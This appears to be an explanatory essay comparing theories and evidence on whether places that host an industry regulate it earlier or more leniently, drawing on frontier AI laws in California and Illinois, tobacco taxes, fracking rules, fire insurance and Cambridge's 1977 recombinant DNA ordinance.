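# Do places that host a technology industry regulate it earlier or more leniently?

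## The question, the terms and four rival answers

Car plants, drug companies and software firms tend to cluster in a few regions. The cities, states and countries around them get most of the jobs and taxes, while people everywhere use the products and bear any harm they cause. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about how this affects regulation. Some expect an industry's home government to regulate it leniently, while others expect that government to regulate first because its officials know the industry best. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in one US state, which has already legislated on AI.

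On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US law on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. According to the state's own announcement, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. New York followed. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to make developers hire an independent outside auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Illinois has far less at stake than California, since none of the leading developers has its headquarters there.

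### Hosts, binding rules, earliness and strictness

A host jurisdiction is a city, state or country where an industry has its main firms, jobs or laboratories. Legal domicile alone does not make a host, since a company can incorporate in Delaware for its corporate law and keep every employee elsewhere. How much a place hosts an industry depends on the measure. By the governor's figures, California has nearly two-thirds of the top 50 AI companies, but it had only 15.7% of US AI job postings in 2024, against 8.8% in Texas and 5.8% in New York. California is therefore the dominant host when measured by headquarters, but several other states also have a stake in the industry's jobs.

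A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or a court can enforce. This excludes voluntary commitments and much of what the US federal government has done on AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as executive and voluntary, with binding rules coming from the states and sector regulators.

Earliness is the order in which jurisdictions enact a binding rule on the same matter. The order is based on the date of enactment, but a rule can take effect much later. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

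Strictness is how much a rule demands, which depends on whom it covers, what they must do, who checks compliance, and what the penalties are. A statute can be strict on one of these and lenient on another. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, but no outside auditor has to check that a developer follows its own framework. Asking only whether California "led" on frontier AI would miss that the law, though first, is mild on who checks compliance.

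### Why hosts might go easy

On the leniency view, hosts regulate later or more mildly because they bear the cost of regulation and the firms have influence. In the classic source for this view, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture.

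Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, but each voter lost little and would have had to spend time finding out how. The oil companies each gained a great deal and knew it. Such an industry can offer a political party the votes and resources it needs, and the party can safely ignore everyone else. Stigler thought the smallest industries could not gain political influence at all unless they had some special advantage, such as being concentrated in a thinly populated jurisdiction. Hosting matters in this account because a few thousand jobs, negligible in a national electorate, can dominate a small state.

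Capture is not the same as leniency, though. In Stigler's account, industries mostly want rules, such as price floors, barriers to new entrants and curbs on substitutes. By the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that competed with railroads to a payload of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 for trucks that did not. These limits were harsh on truckers and helped the railroads. A captured host might therefore regulate early and heavily, in ways that hurt newcomers. The leniency view also has to assume that the leading local firms expect the rule to hurt them more than it hurts their rivals.

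Later writers narrowed Stigler's thesis. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, modelled a regulator who seeks votes and can win them with either higher profits for producers or lower prices for consumers. Such a regulator does best at the price where an extra dollar of profit wins as much support as the price cut that would cost producers a dollar. If consumers object at all to higher prices, that price is below the one a monopolist would choose, so no single group gets everything it wants. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. The narrower claim that survives is that politicians everywhere balance producers against the public, and give producers more weight where their employees, suppliers and investors vote.

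Exit threats add to that weight. A firm warns, or lets people infer, that it will move if lawmakers adopt a rule. Only a host can receive such a threat, since other places have no industry to lose. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, reviewed the research on environmental rules and found that strict ones had little effect on where firms locate, partly because compliance costs are modest. They cite an argument by Debora Spar and David Yoffie that competition among jurisdictions lowers standards only when products or key inputs are similar everywhere, rules differ a lot between places, and both sunk costs and the costs of doing business elsewhere are low. Those conditions seldom all hold at once.

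A firm's empty threat to leave can still influence regulation. Vogel and Kagan allow for a "political drag effect", in which governments hold back from protections their citizens want because they fear losing business, even if the fear is groundless. Studies of where firms actually move cannot rule this out, because governments hold back before any firm moves.

### Why hosts might go first

The early-action view starts from the fixed cost of regulating a new area. As Mulligan and Shleifer point out in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation* (2005), lawmakers must agree on a text, and somebody must set up an office, staff it and find violators. In their model, a state regulates an activity once the number of disputes the activity causes, multiplied by the net benefit of regulating each one, exceeds that fixed cost. Large states therefore tend to regulate first, although the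 affected population matters rather than the total. Their example is mining, which is common in West Virginia and uncommon in Georgia, so West Virginia may benefit enough from mining law to justify the fixed cost despite its small population.

Hosting can also lower the fixed cost, if people nearby already understand the industry. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which laid the groundwork for SB 53, came from experts convened by Governor Newsom, including academics from Stanford and Berkeley. Hosting may also affect salience, meaning how much voters notice an issue. In *Industry Size and Regulation*, Law and McLaughlin (2021) set out the argument that voters see a large industry around them, and politicians gain by acting on what voters see.

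David Vogel explains California's early environmental rules in a similar way. In a summary of his book *California Greenin'* that Zeringue (2018) published, he credits citizens' campaigns, a capable state bureaucracy and allies in business. Los Angeles real estate firms backed pollution control because dirty air was bad for them, and steamship lines and the Southern Pacific Railroad lobbied for wilderness protection because tourists would pay to visit. In both examples, the firms that backed the rule stood to gain from it and were not the polluters.

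The view is weaker for frontier AI because the people whom a dangerous model might harm could live anywhere, whereas miners at risk live near the mine. Having the laboratory nearby therefore adds little to the number of residents whom a rule protects, so any effect would have to come mostly from expertise and salience.

### Going first with a rule the industry can accept

On the early-but-mild view, which combines the two, hosts regulate first, with a law the industry can live with, and stricter laws come later or elsewhere. *Regulating American Industries* (Schneiberg and Bartley, 2001), a study of how US states came to regulate fire insurance rates, describes this tactic. When hostile political forces threaten broad intervention, firms try to pre-empt it with weaker measures that rely on publicity, limit regulators' powers or serve some corporate interest. The paper predicts that the tactic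 will fail as the industry's opponents grow stronger. If so, the first law should be weakest where the industry is strongest, which will often be in the place that hosts it.

Mulligan and Shleifer's theory explains why other states follow the first. A state that imitates an existing law has a lower fixed cost because it can use the earlier state's text and some of its experience. Illinois looks like an example. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an act that closely tracks California's definitions and thresholds and adds an audit requirement.

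There are two reasons to doubt that industry designed that sequence. First, many firms fought the California bill, and Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the largest spent millions on a last-ditch campaign to stop it. Firms do not usually oppose a law they asked for, though they might do so to make a mild law milder. Second, lawmakers learning from one another would also produce a light first statute and a heavier third one. Telling these explanations apart requires following a bill from introduction to signature to see which duties were removed and who asked for their removal.

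### Causes that have nothing to do with hosting

The last view is that party control, wealth, size and legislative capacity explain who regulates, and that the location of firms adds little. Size has the best statistical support. Marginal Revolution's *Population predicts regulation* (2021) reports that doubling a state's population is associated with 22 to 33 percent more regulation. Capacity also matters, at least in fire insurance. Schneiberg and Bartley found regulation more likely in states that had built up administrative machinery and where farmers and small businesses could take on the companies, neither of which depends on where the insurers had their offices.

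The effect of party is harder to judge. Democratic governors signed all three of the frontier AI laws, but the Daily Herald reported that the Illinois House passed its bill unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Party may affect which bills get a hearing more than how members vote.

### How a state can bind firms located elsewhere

Market-access leverage is the power a state has over firms based elsewhere because they want to sell in that state. Illinois used it to regulate companies in San Francisco. Vogel calls the best-known version the "California effect", after the state whose car emission standards have led the United States since the early 1970s.

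A large, rich market sets a strict standard, and firms that want to sell there redesign their products to meet it. They then press their own governments to adopt the same standard, because they would rather make one version than two and want their domestic rivals to face the same expense. Canada, for example, tightened its car emission rules in response to changes in California and Washington. The opposite pattern is the "Delaware effect", in which jurisdictions loosen their rules to attract business, as US states did when they competed for company charters.

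Vogel and Kagan list four conditions under which the California effect is most likely: the rule governs a product rather than how it is made; the strict market is large relative to the other; meeting the standard costs little compared with the value of access; and the strict standard comes from a major export market and is well above the one at home. When the European Community banned beef raised with hormones, the United States kept using them and gave up the sales because adjusting would have cost too much. When the Community acted against leg-hold traps in the fur trade, its trading partners adjusted because the change was cheap.

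The condition about products is the most important for AI. As Fritz Scharpf observed, steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with costly emission controls, so a buyer's government has little control over the furnace. The statistical evidence fits this distinction between products and production. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied what states' industries spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, which largely concerns production, and found at best a minor role for California. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, a cross-country study of car emission standards, which apply to a product, reports evidence consistent with the effect.

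Frontier AI rules resemble furnace rules because both govern how a company operates. The AI rules cover how a developer assesses and documents risk, and chatbot users cannot tell whether the developer has been audited. The two differ because a developer typically trains one model and sells it everywhere, whereas a steelmaker can run a clean furnace in one country and a dirty one in another. An audit done for Illinois therefore also covers the model used in Texas.

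This kind of leverage also weakens companies' threats to leave. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws apply according to where users are, regardless of where the company is based. If a developer moved from San Francisco to Austin, California would lose the jobs and taxes, but the developer would still have to obey those laws for as long as it served Californians. It could escape them by withdrawing from the California market, but that would be expensive. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the US AI market.

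### A small model, for illustration

A little algebra shows how these arguments interact. Suppose that lawmakers choose a level of strictness, s. A share m of the people whom the rule protects live in their state, and a share c of the compliance cost falls there. Each unit of strictness brings a benefit b, and k sets how steeply the cost rises. The state's net gain is

m·b·s − c·k·s²/2

The gain is largest where one more unit of strictness adds as much benefit as cost, that is, where mb = cks. The best choice is therefore s = mb/(ck), which gives a gain of m²b²/(2ck). The state acts only if this gain exceeds a fixed cost F.

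Take m = 0.12 and c = 0.6 for a host, roughly California's share of the US population and of the top AI companies. Take m = 0.037 and c = 0.01 for a non-host of about the size of Illinois. The unit of strictness is arbitrary, so only the comparisons mean anything. With k = 1 throughout:

| Case | m | c | b | Best strictness | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-host | 0.037 | 0.01 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.068 |
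| Host | 0.12 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| Host that bears only a tenth of the cost | 0.12 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.072 |
| Host that sees three times the benefit | 0.12 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.108 |

In the basic comparison, a place that doesn't host the industry prefers a far stricter rule and gains more from having one, so it should also regulate sooner. This is the leniency view, and its prediction about timing is wrong for frontier AI.

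The prediction that the host regulates later is less robust than the prediction that it regulates more leniently. Strictness depends on m/c, while the gain, which determines timing, depends on m²/c, so a large population does more to make a state regulate early than to make it regulate strictly. The figure of 0.6 for the host's share of the cost is also surely too high, because shareholders and customers all over the world bear part of a California company's compliance costs. If the host's share falls to about 0.1, it gains slightly more than the non-host and would go first. It would want an equally strict rule only if its share fell to about 0.03.

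If expertise or salience makes the host's perceived benefit three times as large, the host similarly regulates first and keeps its rules mild. A lower F for the host would change only the timing, since F does not appear in the formula for s.

Imitation can explain why a non-host legislates after the host and more strictly. Suppose the cost of legislating, F, is 0.08 and the host sees the tripled benefit. The host legislates, but the non-host does not, because it would gain only 0.068. Now suppose the host's text cuts the cost for followers to 0.04. The host's rule already gives the non-host some protection, so the non-host would gain only about 0.048 from its own. That still exceeds the cost, so it enacts a stricter rule.

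The model exaggerates the gap. The Illinois act adds an audit and some further duties to California's, which makes it far less than eighteen times as demanding. The model leaves out that firms can abandon a small market whose rules are too demanding, and that lawmakers who copy a text inherit most of its limits. It also leaves out lobbying, though lobbying and exit threats can be treated as making legislators act as if c were higher than it is.

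### Why California cannot settle the question alone

California hosts the AI industry, but it also has about 39 million people, an economy that the governor's office ranks fourth in the world, a Democratic government and a full-time legislature. Any one of these could produce an early AI law on its own. California also regulates nearly everything more heavily than other states do, including industries that mostly have no special tie to the state. Law and McLaughlin counted the restrictions that state rules place on each industry in 44 states and the District of Columbia. California had the most, with an average of about 3,500 per industry, compared with about 2,700 in New York and 177 in South Dakota.

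Each case needs a comparison place, ideally one that matches the host in size, wealth and politics and lacks only the firms. For AI, Illinois is the closest match to California, though it has a third of the population. Texas is useful as a host with different politics, since it has a Republican government and had the second-largest share of AI job postings in 2024. One can also compare how the same state treats industries it does and does not host.

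All of these comparisons are imperfect, because New York has AI jobs of its own and states watch one another. Illinois legislators had California's statute to refer to when they wrote their bill, so the Illinois act is weak evidence of what a state without the industry would have done if it had legislated first.

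## What comparisons across states and industries show

To separate the effect of hosting an industry from the effects of size, wealth and politics, researchers have to compare many states. A good test requires data on how much of the industry each state has, when each state acted, and how strict its rule is. Researchers rarely have all three. The best data on industry size include no dates, and the studies of state AI laws lack a good measure of the local AI industry. Older industries, especially tobacco, oil and gas, and fire insurance, offer more informative tests.

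### Larger industries face more rules

Law and McLaughlin's counts of restrictions are based on words such as "shall", "must" and "may not" in each state's regulations. Software estimated which industries each restriction applied to. They matched the 2020 counts with employment figures, which gave them 3,454 state-industry pairs, with industries ranging from hospitals to logging.

In comparisons of the same industry across states, 68 of the 81 industries faced significantly more restrictions in states where they employed more people. In comparisons of industries within the same state, larger industries faced significantly more restrictions in 25 of 45 jurisdictions. California was not among the 25. Its estimate is positive but imprecise, and industry size accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how heavily it regulates its industries. This fits the view that other causes explain regulation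 better than it fits the view that hosts regulate earlier or the view that they regulate more leniently.

When Law and McLaughlin pooled all the states and industries, the result depended on what they held constant:

| Held constant | Extra restrictions on an industry that is 10% larger |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9% |
| Differences between states | 1.4% |
| Differences between industries | 2.3% |
| Both | 0.5% |

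The estimate of 0.5% comes closest to a test of hosting. It holds states constant because New York regulates almost everything heavily, and industries constant because states everywhere regulate chemical plants closely. It then relates restrictions to how much larger or smaller an industry is in a state than one would expect from the size of the state and of the industry nationally. By this estimate, an industry ten times its expected size would face only about 12% more restrictions. The effect is small, but it runs against the leniency view. Law and McLaughlin also found no sign that regulation falls off for very large industries, as it should if the biggest employers can fend off rules. How much of the employment was in large workplaces made no difference either, though that measure misses large companies with many small sites.

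When the analysis used an industry's share of state employment instead of its size, the share was not significant in any version. An industry with fifty thousand workers would be modest in California but would dominate Wyoming. The number of workers should matter if regulation has a fixed cost, whereas the share should matter if firms get lenient treatment through local political weight. Taken at face value, the result favors the fixed-cost account and suggests that a host is a place with a lot of an industry rather than one that depends on it.

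However, the evidence against local dependence is weaker than it looks. Law and McLaughlin measured an industry's size in logarithms. The logarithm of its share of state jobs differs from the logarithm of its size only by a constant for each state, so the two must give the same estimate once the analysis holds states constant. Since size was significant and share was not, they presumably entered share as a plain percentage. On that scale, growth from 0.1% to 1.1% of a state's jobs counts the same as growth from 10% to 11%, although the first is an elevenfold increase.

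Restriction counts also measure how many rules there are, not how strict they are. An outright ban may need only one "may not", while a mild licensing scheme can impose hundreds of duties. Barriers to newcomers, which Stigler thought industries wanted, raise the count just as burdens on the leading firms do. Because the state counts cover a single year, they cannot show whether large industries were regulated early or accumulated rules over a century.

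### Studies of state AI laws

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied the timing of state AI laws in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. They used an event-history model, which in its basic form estimates the chance each year that a state without an AI law will pass its first. Their data cover 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law.

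States with larger economies were more likely to adopt AI laws, and so were states where Democrats controlled the whole government. Both results are significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce an association that strong up to one time in ten. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and the actions of neighboring states made no detectable difference. Unemployment had a clearer effect. States with higher unemployment adopted fewer AI laws, perhaps because lawmakers feared that voters see AI as a threat to jobs. Higher inflation was also associated with fewer laws, but Parinandi and colleagues used the national rate, which cannot explain why one state acted before another.

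Fifteen predictors are a lot for 27 laws, so each estimate is fragile. The model also counts every AI law equally, so Utah's Senate Bill 96 of 2020, which created a partnership between universities and companies to develop AI, has the same weight as a law that restricts companies. A host state that promoted its industry early would therefore look like an early regulator.

Parinandi and colleagues have no variable that measures a state's AI industry. The closest is the state's share of the US economy, which they included partly because large states such as California and Texas have been centers of AI innovation. That share reflects both economic size and hosting the industry, and a test needs to separate the two.

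Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, studied 386 bills from 2025, with at least one from every state. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome instead of estimating each condition's average effect. The six conditions were income, success in reducing poverty, human capital, the business environment, the governor's party and how the state usually votes. A weak business environment was the strongest explanation for bills not passing, followed by low human capital. Rich states that lean Democratic also left many bills unpassed.

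Denford and colleagues suggest that powerful local tech companies may persuade legislators in rich Democratic states to slow or stall bills. They call this speculation, and their data cannot test it because none of the six conditions measures lobbying or the presence of AI companies. Their other findings point to a more ordinary explanation, that rich states introduce more bills and overload their legislatures. The unpassed bills also include those still pending on 20 October 2025. The finding that strong business environments go with fewer failures fits poorly with the idea that industry blocks bills. But the business index covers banks, foreign investment and entrepreneurship, so it is a poor guide to where the AI companies are.

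Kim's August 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, comes closest to directly testing the effect of hosting a technology industry. Kim analyzed more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that bills were more likely to pass in states with more technology employment. Bills were also more likely to pass if they had more co-sponsors or a sponsor politically aligned with the legislature and governor. They were less likely to pass in states with larger economies or better-educated populations.

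The result on employment is evidence against the idea that local tech jobs prevent AI bills from passing. It reveals little about strictness, because the bills in Kim's study deal with school curricula, health care and economic development as well as regulation. The overall correlation could be positive even if a large tech workforce helped promotional bills pass and blocked restrictive ones.

Kim found that a larger economy lowers a bill's chances of passing, while Parinandi and colleagues found that it raises a state's chances of having an AI law. Both can be true if larger states introduce more bills. For example, suppose a large state introduces 40 bills, each with a 10% chance of passing, and a small state introduces five, each with a 20% chance. If the bills pass or fail independently, the large state has about a 99% chance of enacting at least one, and the small state has a 67% chance.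 A state can therefore pass few of its AI bills and still enact the first law of its kind, so pass rates are a poor guide to how early a state regulates.

None of these studies isolates the effect of hosting an industry, and none tests whether lobbying by AI companies blocked or weakened laws across the states. To do so, a researcher would need data on each state's AI jobs or headquarters, separate from its overall size, and would have to code each law by date and strictness. Even then, the question would remain open for frontier AI, because only three states have legislated, which is too few for a useful regression.

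### Cigarette taxes in tobacco-growing states

Outside technology, the best statistics supporting the view that places regulate their own industries leniently come from tobacco. Cigarette taxes are easy to compare because every state sets one in cents per pack. In 2009 the major tobacco-growing states charged an average of $0.385 a pack, compared with $1.31 in all other states, according to *State-Level Affordability of Factory-Made Cigarettes among Current US Smokers*. South Carolina had the lowest rate, at 7 cents, and New York the highest, at $2.75.

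Several tobacco-growing states still have low cigarette taxes. KFF's *State Cigarette Excise Tax Rates* (2025) lists $0.37 in Georgia and $1.10 in Kentucky, compared with a national figure of $2.01. The Federation of Tax Administrators' July 2026 table lists $0.60 in Virginia, compared with an average of $2.08.

Tobacco growers lose little from a tobacco tax in their own state. Kentucky has little more than 1% of the US population, so a Kentucky tax barely reduces demand for Kentucky tobacco. If hosting the industry explains the low tax rates, the reason is probably the political influence of farmers and manufacturers, or a local culture that is friendly to smoking, rather than the cost of the tax to the industry.

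Other explanations fit nearly as well. Truth Initiative's *Eliminating smoking disparities in Tobacco Nation* covers a group of Southern and Midwestern states with high smoking rates, whether or not they grow tobacco. Their taxes averaged $1.11 a pack, compared with $2.12 elsewhere, and they spent $1.45 per person on tobacco control, compared with $2.57. States with many smokers may resist taxing them, and low taxes encourage smoking, so these figures cannot separate the industry's influence from that of smokers. Wyoming and Idaho have low taxes, at $0.60 and $0.57, without a tobacco industry to protect. *Stuck in Neutral*, a study of state tobacco policy, found that even California was one of eleven states that did not raise their cigarette tax between 2004 and 2014.

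Tobacco is therefore decent evidence that some host states are lenient, but weak evidence that they are lenient because they host the industry. Tax rates also measure only how strict states are, not which states taxed cigarettes first.

### Fracking rules in oil and gas states

Fracking is a better test because states were responding to a new industry. Drillers pump water, sand and chemicals into shale at high pressure to release oil and gas. The boom began in the late 2000s, and the federal government left most of the regulation to the states. By the end of 2016, 29 states made drillers disclose the chemicals they used, Maryland had a moratorium, and New York and Vermont had banned fracking. Vermont does not sit over a shale basin, so it lost little by banning it.

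Kluttz (2017), in *A Fractured Society*, followed the 34 states that sit over shale basins from 2009 to 2016. He ranked each state's response to fracking as no rule, a disclosure rule, or a ban or moratorium. He measured hosting by the share of the state's economy that came from oil and gas extraction, which averaged 1.8% and reached 16% in Wyoming. Becoming more dependent on the industry had no detectable effect on its own, but it reduced regulation where much of the state lay over productive shale. For a state entirely over shale, his estimates imply that each extra percentage point of dependence cut the odds of a stronger response by about 37%. This supports the view that host states regulate more leniently, but only where the industry had the most to gain.

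The results on political money support that view less. States were more likely to regulate in the year after oil and gas companies increased their donations, perhaps because companies give more when they expect a rule. Environmental groups seem to have mattered more. In the simplest version of the model, one more registered group per 100,000 residents multiplied the odds of a stronger response by 4.6, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 13.4.

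Kluttz then scored how strict the disclosure rules were, this time in 48 states. His index combined whether a state had a rule, to whom drillers had to disclose, whether they had to do so before fracking as well as after, and how many days they had. States that had produced more oil and gas between 1960 and 1999 had stricter rules on this index, as did states with more shale. Kluttz suggests that states with more experience of production already had agencies that could adapt quickly, which is the early-action view's argument about expertise.

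Yet Texas, historically the largest producer, had the mildest disclosure rule of any state that had one, and Idaho had the strictest. The way the index scores states may explain how producers could score well on average when the largest had such a mild rule. States with no rule scored −0.79 and Texas scored 0.27, so having even the mildest rule raised a state's score by more than a point on a scale with a maximum of 1.69. Long-standing producers could have scored well by adopting rules sooner, even if those rules were mild. Confirming this early-but-mild pattern would require a separate analysis of the states that had rules.

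When the average score in a state's region rose by one point, the state's own score rose by about a third of a point the following year. Donations from the oil and gas industry had no effect by themselves, but they were associated with milder rules when unemployment was high. Parinandi and colleagues found that higher unemployment was also associated with fewer AI laws, so an industry's warnings about jobs may have the most influence when unemployment is high.

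When Kluttz replaced the index with a simple yes or no for whether a state had a rule, none of these factors was significant. He argues that the factors that influence whether a state adopts a rule can differ from those that influence how strict it is. He may be right, but the yes-or-no estimates are too imprecise to rule out the same factors driving both.

If states go easy on industry because they fear losing it, those with the most mobile or most polluting firms should respond most to what rival states do. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, tested this on how states enforce federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste. He compared states by the size and growth of their economies, the mobility of their capital and their reliance on polluting industries. Only economic size helped predict which states responded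 to their competitors, and the evidence that smaller economies responded more was modest. In several cases, the only states that responded were those expected to be least vulnerable.

Mining may be an exception. Konisky cites a 2006 study by Woods, who found that states adjusted their enforcement of mine safety rules when it was stricter than their competitors' but not when it was weaker. This is what we would expect if states fear losing mines to laxer rivals.

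### Weak and strong laws on fire insurance

Schneiberg and Bartley separated mild rules from strict ones most clearly. By 1930, thirty-three states had passed laws on what fire insurers could charge. A weak law only barred insurers from discriminating unfairly between similar risks. A strong law also banned excessive rates or let the state's insurance commissioner change the general level of rates. Schneiberg and Bartley modeled the two as competing outcomes, so that in any year a state without a law might pass a weak one, a strong one or neither.

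The strength of farmers and small businesses mattered only for strong laws. These laws were more likely where there were more farms per insurance agent, where small firms made up more of local manufacturing, and where the state had already outlawed price agreements among insurers. Weak laws were more likely after a legislative investigation of the industry, which raised the odds about fivefold. These estimates are rough because the model produces more than twenty of them from 33 laws.

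The ratio of farms to agents is still a reasonable measure of the industry's local political weight, because agents were resident voters and did much of the industry's political work. States passed strict laws where that weight was small, as the leniency view predicts. The model does not include where insurance companies had their headquarters, so the evidence on host states in that stricter sense comes from the historical record.

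New York was home to the dominant insurance companies. After Texas and Kansas passed strong laws, company officials repeatedly warned New York's legislators about the dangers of populist rate control, and New York became the first state to pass a weak law. In 1911 the companies defeated Robert Wagner's attempt to give the state full control of rates. New York adopted a strong law only in 1921, after insurers dropped their opposition. When state insurance commissioners debated a model law, those from New York, Connecticut and Pennsylvania, the leading company states, fought proposals for full control from Midwestern states such as Missouri and Wisconsin.

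States that were not home to the big insurers passed strict laws first, and the host state passed its mild law in response. This case fits the view that host states regulate mildly, but not that they regulate early.

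## Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated early and strictly, unlike the host state in fire insurance, which wrote a mild law after other states had written strict ones. In February 1977 Cambridge passed a binding law on recombinant DNA research that was tougher than the federal guidelines. Ann Arbor, Michigan, another university town, had tried to regulate earlier, but Cambridge's health commissioner knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions. At the time Cambridge had two universities doing the research and no biotechnology industry. The first biotechnology company to settle there, Biogen, came in 1980, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), a history based on city and company records.

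Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Berger (1978) explains in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* that scientists cut a gene out of one organism, attach it to a small piece of DNA from a bacterium and put the result back into the bacterium, which copies it whenever it divides. To guard against escape, laboratories use both physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranges from P1 (a standard laboratory) to P4 (where workers shower on entering and leaving). Biological containment, which has grades such as EK2, uses bacteria that struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

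Scientists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause on some experiments, and in 1975 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, discussed how to resume them safely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to NIH grantees, and the only penalty for violating them was losing the grant. Berger, then a lawyer for New York State, called this a form of self-regulation.

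### Harvard's laboratory and the moratorium

Harvard wanted to convert part of its Biological Laboratories into a P3 facility. The NIH had made a grant of about $500,000 conditional on the new laboratory, and the building work needed the city's approval, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Biotech Hub Expands*. In February 1976 the university announced a public meeting in a local paper's classified ads, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came.

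Opposition began among Harvard's own biologists. One asked whether visitors to the building might be infected, and another threatened to move offices. Worried scientists invited a city councilor to observe the university's internal review, and in June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story that reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime critic of Harvard. This fits the early-action view's claim about expertise, since Cambridge's politicians learned of the risk from people who worked in the field nearby.

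The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee had asked why anyone would single out Cambridge, since an escaped organism could spread anywhere. Vellucci focused on local risks, such as sewers that overflowed into the Charles River, and activists warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow toward a daycare center. Treating the risk as local also helped legally, because Massachusetts cities had broad powers to remove causes of sickness.

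The council voted five to four to impose a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work, but *Current Opinion*, an account from the time by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, reports that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The words "good faith" suggest that the council was relying on the universities to cooperate.

### The citizens' review board

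The council also asked for a review board. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why it would have no biologists. He expected a panel split between supporters and opponents to spend its time trying to win over the neutral members, and he thought knowledgeable scientists without a fixed opinion would be hard to find. He chose residents instead, including a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. Sullivan named the city's health commissioner as chair, but The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* later identified the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, as chairman. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University sociologist, was also a member.

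The board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reports that the board's work impressed both George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it.

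In its report, the board credited its broad membership with keeping its deliberations free of the worry that the universities would lose money or researchers would leave if the city banned the work. According to the leniency view, this worry leads hosts to regulate less strictly. This is the board's own account, but the ordinance it proposed did place some burden on the universities.

### What the ordinance added to the federal guidelines

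On 7 February 1977 Vellucci's amendment to ban the research failed, and the council passed the board's recommendations by nine votes to none, with Vellucci in favor. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the federal guidelines into local law and added to them:

| | Federal guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Laboratories with NIH grants | Anyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city |
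| Penalty | Loss of the grant | $200 a day, and the city may close the facility |
| Riskiest work allowed | P4 | P3 with EK2 |
| Biological containment at P3 | Depends on the experiment | Always EK2 or better |
| Who checks | The institution's own committee | That committee, with a city-approved community member, and a new city committee |

Laboratories also had to write a safety manual, train all their staff, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether bacteria had survived in workers' intestines. They had to report unusual illnesses to the health commissioner. The new Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed every research proposal and could visit laboratories. If the NIH later relaxed the containment level for an experiment, the committee still had to approve that experiment.

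The fine was trivial for Harvard, but the city's rules did restrict research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the provost that the city prohibited experiments he wanted to do and the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, feared delays under the city's rules and did crucial gene-cloning work at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory.

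Cambridge could be strict in 1977 partly because it did not yet host a commercial biotechnology industry. Genentech, the industry's pioneer, had been founded in California only the year before, and Biogen did not yet exist. No company in Cambridge would lose a product or threaten to move, and the two institutions that had to comply could hardly relocate. Hosting the research did not guarantee a rule either, since Boston was home to Harvard Medical School's laboratories but passed nothing until companies arrived.

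### The universities turn to Congress

Harvard had more success lobbying in Washington. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The bill would also have let cities set stricter rules. A geneticist at Stanford University School of Medicine (1977) wrote to Kennedy, objecting that every locality would reopen the debate, leaving safety standards unsettled.

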